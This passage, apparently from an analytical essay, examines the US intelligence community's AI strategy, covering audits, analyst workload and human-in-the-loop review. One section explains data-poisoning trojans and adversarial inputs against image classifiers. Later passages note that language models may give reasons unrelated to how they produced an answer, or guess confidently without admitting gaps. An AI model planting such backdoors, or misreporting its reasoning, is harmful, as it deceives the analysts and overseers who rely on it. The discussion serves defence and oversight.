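Later in 2019 Nancy Morgan, the IC's chief data officer, said that the IC was setting up an "AIM Innovation Hub" in Washington to work with industry and adopt its products quickly, MeriTalk reported. This sounds much like the planned AIM Center, but it is unclear whether either opened. AIM's cost is also unclear, because the government publishes only totals for intelligence spending. The deputy chief information officer whom OODA Loop quoted called AIM a "concept…vision…idea", which fits a plan for coordinating existing projects better than a programme with a large budget of its own.

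Oversight started early but on a small scale. Federal Times (2019) reported that by November 2019 the IC's Inspector General had begun "mapping the landscape" of AI projects, with help from academics and industry. According to MeriTalk, the Inspector General also warned that agencies were investing in AI for their missions without a matching investment in oversight, which could create an "accountability deficit".

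By 2024 ODNI had a chief AI officer, and a council of such officers coordinated work across the agencies. ClearanceJobs wrote that Gordon's initiative had launched this effort. In December 2022 Congress required agencies by law to identify and quickly adopt useful AI, and told the Director to issue guidelines. *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* also required inspectors general to audit each agency's progress and report what was holding it back. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2024) noted in its own audit that they had two years to do this.

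The audits unexpectedly showed that the agencies were now waiting for ODNI, whereas Gordon's difficulty had been that ODNI could not make them follow its plan. *DOJ OIG Releases Report on DEA's and FBI's Efforts* (2024) announced an audit of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The Inspector General found that ten of the 15 provisions in that audit depended on ODNI. Of the other five, the FBI had completed three and the drug agency's intelligence office four.

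The Treasury's intelligence office had no AI, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Staff told the auditors that the main obstacle was money. The office had asked for funds to explore AI in 2025, but the Treasury left them out of its budget request. The office also lacked trained people and computers that could run AI, and it was delaying its own policy until the Director issued guidance. ODNI had contacted the office about only two of the 16 provisions that required the Director to coordinate or consult with it.

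The office is a good test of the rule that models belong to everyone, because a small agency with no AI should benefit from other agencies' models. Five years after the strategy, the office had none of these models and could not have run them if it had. The audit mostly covers the period up to April 2024, and the office expected to finish moving to a secure cloud early in 2025, so its position may have improved since.

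Larger agencies were reporting much more activity by then. The FBI doubled its AI applications in a year, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory had 315 entries, 31 percent more than in 2024, and 188 of them were in active use. The department withheld some information, so the true figures may be higher. According to the article on Simple News Channel, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year, for tasks such as translation and processing large datasets, and was trying to get AI to its officers abroad.

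These counts show that AI is now common in the big agencies, but they are a poor measure of how far it has spread. In June 2019, Nextgov had already reported "hundreds" of AI initiatives across the IC, and analysts may never get to use a project that the CIA tests. A better measure would be how many analysts use AI every week and what they use it for.

In August 2025 Intelligence Community News reported that ODNI was to shrink by 40 percent. Agencies with their own money and engineers can manage with less help from ODNI. But the Treasury's auditors expected the department's intelligence office to rely on the work of larger agencies, and ODNI was responsible for getting those agencies to share it.

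## Trust in machines and the analyst's judgment

Even an agency with shared data and good software has to decide which parts of an analyst's work to give to machines. Gordon wanted machines to be "partners", and she seems to have put this very strongly at the DoDIIS conference in August 2018. C4ISRNET reported that she called the need to get machines as partners one of the "two most existential threats" facing the intelligence community. She almost certainly meant that the threat was failing to achieve this partnership, not the partnership itself, because C4ISRNET's earlier report of the speech also named security clearance reform, which the agencies needed, as an existential threat. The reporter was paraphrasing, so her exact wording has to come from the video, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2018 DODIIS Worldwide Conference* (2018).

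Two months later, at an Army association panel, Gordon said the agencies had to get "better and better and better at using machines as partners", according to the captions published with a video of the panel by DVIDS, the Defense Department's media service. She said the growing mass of data offered answers and threatened "to overwhelm us at the same time".

### Counting and judging

Gordon thought AI was good at counting things and poor at judging which changes mattered. Dean Souleles, chief technology adviser to the holder of her post, had a similar rule of thumb that machines would answer who, what, where and when, and analysts would keep how, why and what if. Gordon told the Army audience that a world full of data supplied "a lot of whats", "but you need to know a lot of whys", and that intelligence was at its best when it explained why an adversary was doing something.

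The machine's work is harder to separate from the analyst's judgment than it sounds. Suppose a program counts forty trucks outside a depot. Whether forty is worth reporting depends on how many were there last month, and perhaps on whether it is harvest time. If the program reports only "unusual" counts, whoever chose the threshold has already made part of that judgment. Analysts may also have learned what normal looks like by counting trucks for years, and new recruits who never do it will need another way to learn.

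In September 2017, Melissa Drisko, deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the question of what analysts would look like in ten years "kind of scary" and wondered whether AI would make the role obsolete, according to FCW's *Spy chiefs set sights on AI and cyber*. Rob High of IBM, which sold AI systems, was more optimistic a year later. The National Archives' *IARPA Director, Leading Program Scientists Tout “Human Machine Team”* (2018) summarised his argument that people and machines together would consistently beat machines alone, which he based on IBM's experience with chess and its Watson system. Chess is a poor guide to intelligence work, where analysts have incomplete information and some of it may be faked.

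### More alerts for the same analysts

In April 2018, Gordon told the GEOINT Symposium that work on "single-domain AI" could "make the problem worse in the short haul". It would give more information to analysts who still had "limited ability to sense-make", Trajectory Magazine reported.

In an invented example, an agency has 1,000,000 satellite images, and 1,000 of them show a missile launcher. Its detector catches 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other images. This produces 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 9% of the alerts are right. Launchers are so rare that even a small error rate on the other images produces more false alerts than correct ones. For about half the alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand of the images without a launcher.

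False alarms are the smaller part of the burden on analysts, though. Suppose that without a detector, they could check only 10,000 randomly chosen images but never missed a launcher. Looking at an image takes 30 seconds, and working out what a launcher is doing there takes an hour.

| | Analysts check a random sample | Detector screens everything |
|---|---|---|
| Images people look at | 10,000 | 10,940 |
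| Launchers found | about 10 | about 950 |
| Hours spent looking | 83 | 91 |
| Hours spent judging | 10 | 950 |
| Total hours | 93 | 1,041 |

The detector finds 95 times as many launchers for almost the same amount of looking. But it also gives the analysts eleven times as much work, nearly all of it the kind that Gordon said machines couldn't do. Unless the agency hires more people, analysts won't be able to explain most of the launchers.

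A second type of intelligence would reduce the false alarms. Another detector, with the same error rates, could listen for the launcher's radio signals, and the agency could pass on an alert only when both detectors agree. About 902 correct alerts and only 100 false ones would remain, so 90% would be right. But the agency would miss 98 launchers instead of 50. These figures also depend on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes, and a good decoy with a radio transmitter inside would fool both.

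This is the best argument for relating several kinds of data, and it makes the order of investments in the AIM strategy awkward. Gordon sponsored a plan to buy single-purpose AI first and fund sense-making last, nine months after she had warned about that combination. In ODNI's defence, the single-purpose programs were for sale and nobody knew how to build the rest. But an agency could have decided in advance how many alerts its analysts could handle and which ones they should see first. At the symposium, Gordon proposed investing in human critical thinking. She said she loved that the IC was developing people "whose first language will be Python", but that their algorithms would not be enough "if we don't understand how it makes mistakes".

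### How AI fails, and who might make it fail

Gordon discussed those mistakes at the Kalaris conference in September 2019, after she had left office. She argued for assurance on the grounds that a wrong target, unlike a wrong film recommendation, does harm. She also said that algorithms carry human opinion, and that adversaries might try to corrupt the IC's decisions as well as steal its data.

In the AIM strategy, ODNI wrote that there was "very little theory" to predict when machine-learning systems would fail, or even whether they would work as expected, and called this "not acceptable" for any national security system. It said the leading software had been written for science, with "no notion of cyber security". The strategy also directed agencies to "aggressively pursue shovel-ready opportunities" to adopt commercial AI.

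A classifier can fail even when no adversary is trying to fool it. One trained on photographs taken on the ground may not recognise the same objects from above. Souleles said in Federal News Network's *Intelligence community laying foundation for AI data analysis* that a program trained on video of desert checkpoints shouldn't be expected to work over jungle. He borrowed a medical term and told agencies to avoid "off-label use". This is harder for agencies than for companies because the right examples are scarce. Google has countless pictures of cats, he said, but nobody has tens of millions of good pictures of missile launchers from space. He also pointed out to Defense One that an agency can't send its secret images to an online crowd of paid labellers.

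Even a well-trained program gets worse as the world changes, for example when an army repaints its vehicles or buys new ones. ODNI called this "concept drift". Its answer was to set measures of success before a project starts, monitor performance continuously and replace old training data.

That is good engineering, but a company can do it much more easily than a spy agency. A streaming service learns within minutes whether a customer watched the film it recommended, but nobody tells an agency which launchers it missed. In the invented example, the first detector rejects 989,060 images, 50 of which contain launchers. An analyst checking rejected images at random would have to look at nearly 20,000 on average to find one, which would take about 165 hours, so a detector could get much worse before anyone noticed.

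An adversary can also cause failures on purpose. Jason Matheny, a former head of the IC's research agency, told Defense One that current methods were "brittle". He worried about trojans, misleading data planted in a system. An adversary might slip in training pictures of tanks that have a certain mark painted on them and are labelled as trucks. The finished classifier would pass every ordinary test, but would mistake real tanks for trucks once the adversary painted the mark on them. Matheny thought work on security was still "piecemeal".

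An enemy can also change a program's input without touching the program itself. ODNI cited research in which altering a single pixel was enough to fool an image classifier. RAND describes the general method, in which an attacker analyses the numbers inside a neural network to calculate which changes to an input will produce the wrong answer. In a famous case, the pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made a program classify it as a rifle.

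RAND also noted, with some reason, that many of the proposed attacks have "questionable real-world relevance". Foreign armies can't edit the pixels in an American satellite's pictures, and hiding equipment under a tarpaulin is easier than designing a pattern to fool an algorithm. But if an agency builds its detector on a model that anyone can download, as ODNI's enthusiasm for open-source AI encouraged, an adversary can download the same model and practise fooling it. Further training in secret would make this harder but not impossible.

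### Can an explanation replace a reviewer?

ODNI concluded that agencies needed "recurring human involvement" because classifiers were so easy to fool. Gordon's remarks at the Kalaris conference are difficult to reconcile with this. She said events would move too fast for people to be in every loop, so the IC needed systems that could explain themselves and were protected against tampering.

The agency heads who spoke in September 2017 had been more conservative. Admiral Mike Rogers, who ran the National Security Agency, told the conference that FCW covered that he didn't see "us abdicating everything to a machine" and wanted to ask where the technology made sense. Cardillo, still director of the NGA, was thinking of the people who read intelligence when he said the agencies had to "hold on to credibility or we'll lose our lifeline". Rogers's approach is compatible with Gordon's, since some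 tasks may make sense without a person in the loop. Cardillo's worry is harder to meet, because a president who asks why the IC believes something won't accept that a program gave it a high score.

The value of Gordon's alternative depends on when somebody reads the explanation. Anyone who reads it before the agency acts is reviewing the decision, which puts a person back in the loop. Reading it afterwards can help to correct the program or establish blame, but it can't stop the mistake. So explanation can replace review only where a mistake is easy to undo. It could work for blocking a suspicious network connection for ten minutes, but not for a missile strike, however fast events are moving.

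ODNI's strategy contains the beginnings of such a rule. It required every system to show its reasons to users and overseers, but systems that made life-critical decisions, or decisions about classifying and distributing documents, also had to offer "some degree of proof of correctness". Such proof is possible for documents, because an engineer can specify that no secret file may reach an account without clearance and prove that the software enforces this. But nobody can define as precisely how a hidden missile launcher looks in a photograph, so it is impossible to prove that a classifier is right about one.

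Explanations were also scarce. Most accurate neural networks "are not easily interpretable", Matheny told Defense One in January 2020. Jana Eggers, who ran an AI company working with the defence contractor Raytheon, had switched some of her national security work to genetic algorithms, which improve in steps that people can trace. She said that making neural networks transparent took a lot of computing power. The problem remained when the University of Virginia's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* later discussed large language models. One panellist, McAuliffe, said that AI able to explain its decisions and reasoning did not yet exist in government or industry. A language model can write out reasons for an answer, but they may have little to do with how it produced that answer.

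The National Security Agency used AI more modestly, to help audit its analysts' searches of intercepted communications. The analysts search for particular people, and auditors check that the searches obey the law. According to Souleles, the agency used past audits to train a program that predicts whether a search is reportable "with pretty high accuracy". The auditors still decide, but they can get to the doubtful cases sooner. The program may miss what earlier auditors missed, so someone should also check searches it doesn't flag. This seems a better model for human-machine teaming than Gordon's, at least where the work can wait a day.

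Accountability is a separate difficulty. *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* (Skiadas, 2025) still treated it as an open question whether more algorithmic help would improve decisions or make it harder to hold anyone accountable for mistakes. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't settle this, because an analyst who has to approve 10,940 alerts at 30 seconds each can be blamed for mistakes without having had time to exercise much judgment.

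### Privacy and the 2020 principles

In 2017 Gordon complained that people often set up security and privacy "as an either-or" and said that officials would have to reframe the conversation with the public. A year later, at DoDIIS, she acknowledged that AI would require changes in IC policy to protect privacy and civil liberties, as Chasen Thoennes reported for the Defense Intelligence Agency. At the Kalaris conference, according to Nextgov, she said AI ethics was "perhaps even more important" for national security than for anyone else because the agencies work with powers the American people give them. She thought the government was better able than companies to deal with AI ethics.

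Gordon's plans for data made the problem harder. A car-park camera, a phone's location and a shopping record each reveal little about a person, but someone who combines them can reconstruct that person's day. When analysts had to do this by hand, the labor involved limited an agency to a few suspects, which protected everyone else. Multimodal AI removes that protection. As it improves at the sense-making Gordon wanted, the public has to rely more on rules for protection.

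Gordon told the Kalaris audience that the IC was already working on a framework for responsible use of AI. It appeared on 23 July 2020, almost a year after she resigned, when John Ratcliffe was Director of National Intelligence, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). Although the framework was not her policy, it covers much of what she had asked for.

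In ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, the agencies promise to obey the law, protect privacy and civil rights, take "affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias" and set up ways to identify who is responsible for what AI does. They also promise to temper "technological guidance" with human judgment. That is a sensible aim, but the principles don't specify who must approve what, so they don't settle the dispute over the human's place in the loop.

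Transparency to the public applies only "within the bounds of security", which is a large exception but an unavoidable one for a spy agency. Citizens can't inspect a secret classifier, so they have to trust inspectors general and congressional committees to do it for them. The intelligence community's own Inspector General had warned in 2019 that spending on oversight wasn't keeping up with spending on AI.

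### Generative AI and the limits of 2019

In her comments on technology after 2019, Gordon's emphasis moved from acquiring it to using it well. In August 2021 she said the Defense Department had more technology available than it could reasonably use, according to SMA (2021), a Pentagon research programme that hosted her. In *Better Questions*, an undated episode of her podcast Understandable Insights, she and her co-host assessed AI by asking four questions: what problem it solves, what has to be true for it to work, who has an incentive to promote it, and what its indirect effects are. They also discussed the gap between impressive demonstrations and real adoption.

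Generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, alarmed Gordon more than classifiers had. She told the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney in 2023 that 2022 was "the last time we talked about AI in the future". She said companies were deploying language models at a "mind blowing" speed, largely without agreeing on first principles that would limit misuse. "I do think we need some controls," she said, and she thought government should set them.

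Gordon was answering a question about regulation and social harms, not proposing how spy agencies should use AI. She was also wary of rules about what people may say, and doubted that European or Australian law would transfer easily to the United States. She said that if forced to choose between national security and privacy, she would choose privacy "every day of the week and twice on Sundays". That is a stronger position than she had taken in office, when she refused to choose between them.

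In the same interview she was fairly confident that the IC could detect forgeries. She said most were "single modal", meaning that someone could fake a video but would struggle to make the time, place and accompanying data agree with it. This is the two-detector argument again, and it works only if the forger can't fake both sources. She expected detection to get harder, and it probably has, since companies now sell models that handle text, images and sound together. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicted that AI would "supercharge disinformation and fabrication" and concluded that human spies would matter more, partly because they can help to corroborate technical collection. A forger also still has to get false evidence in front of sensors the agency controls, which is much harder than posting a video.

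Other limits on AI from Gordon's time have eased further. Souleles told Federal News Network that AI did only "very specific small things" and couldn't significantly replace human thinking. That fairly described a picture classifier, but by late 2026 the best general models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can also relate different kinds of information and propose reasons for an event, so machines are no longer limited to the who, what, where and when that Souleles described.

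Analysts may not be able to rely on the reasons AI gives. At the University of Virginia panel, Hersman warned that AI tended not to indicate when it didn't know an answer, which could leave analysts unaware of gaps in their own knowledge.

A hypothetical example shows the harm that reluctance can do. Two models each fail to answer 200 of 1,000 questions correctly. One guesses on 60% of those 200 and gives 120 wrong answers, while the other guesses on only 5% and gives ten. Both leave the rest unanswered. Analysts would much prefer the second model, because they can fill an admitted gap from another source but may mistake a confident error for a finding. Real models also differ in how many questions they answer correctly, so a low guessing rate alone doesn't make one the better choice.

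An agency can check for this before buying a model by asking it questions whose answers the agency already knows. But this test covers only settled facts. When an analyst asks why a foreign leader moved troops, the agency often has nothing to check the model's answer against for months or years, and the model's record on factual questions may be a poor guide to how well it judges intent.

The University of Virginia panel also heard that policymakers who can't see the sources and methods behind the IC's conclusions may turn to their own language models for advice. Those models lack access to the secret evidence, but they answer immediately and generate as many reasons as the user asks for. Cardillo worried in 2017 that the agencies would lose their credibility by using AI carelessly, but they could also lose it if policymakers come to trust their own chatbots more.
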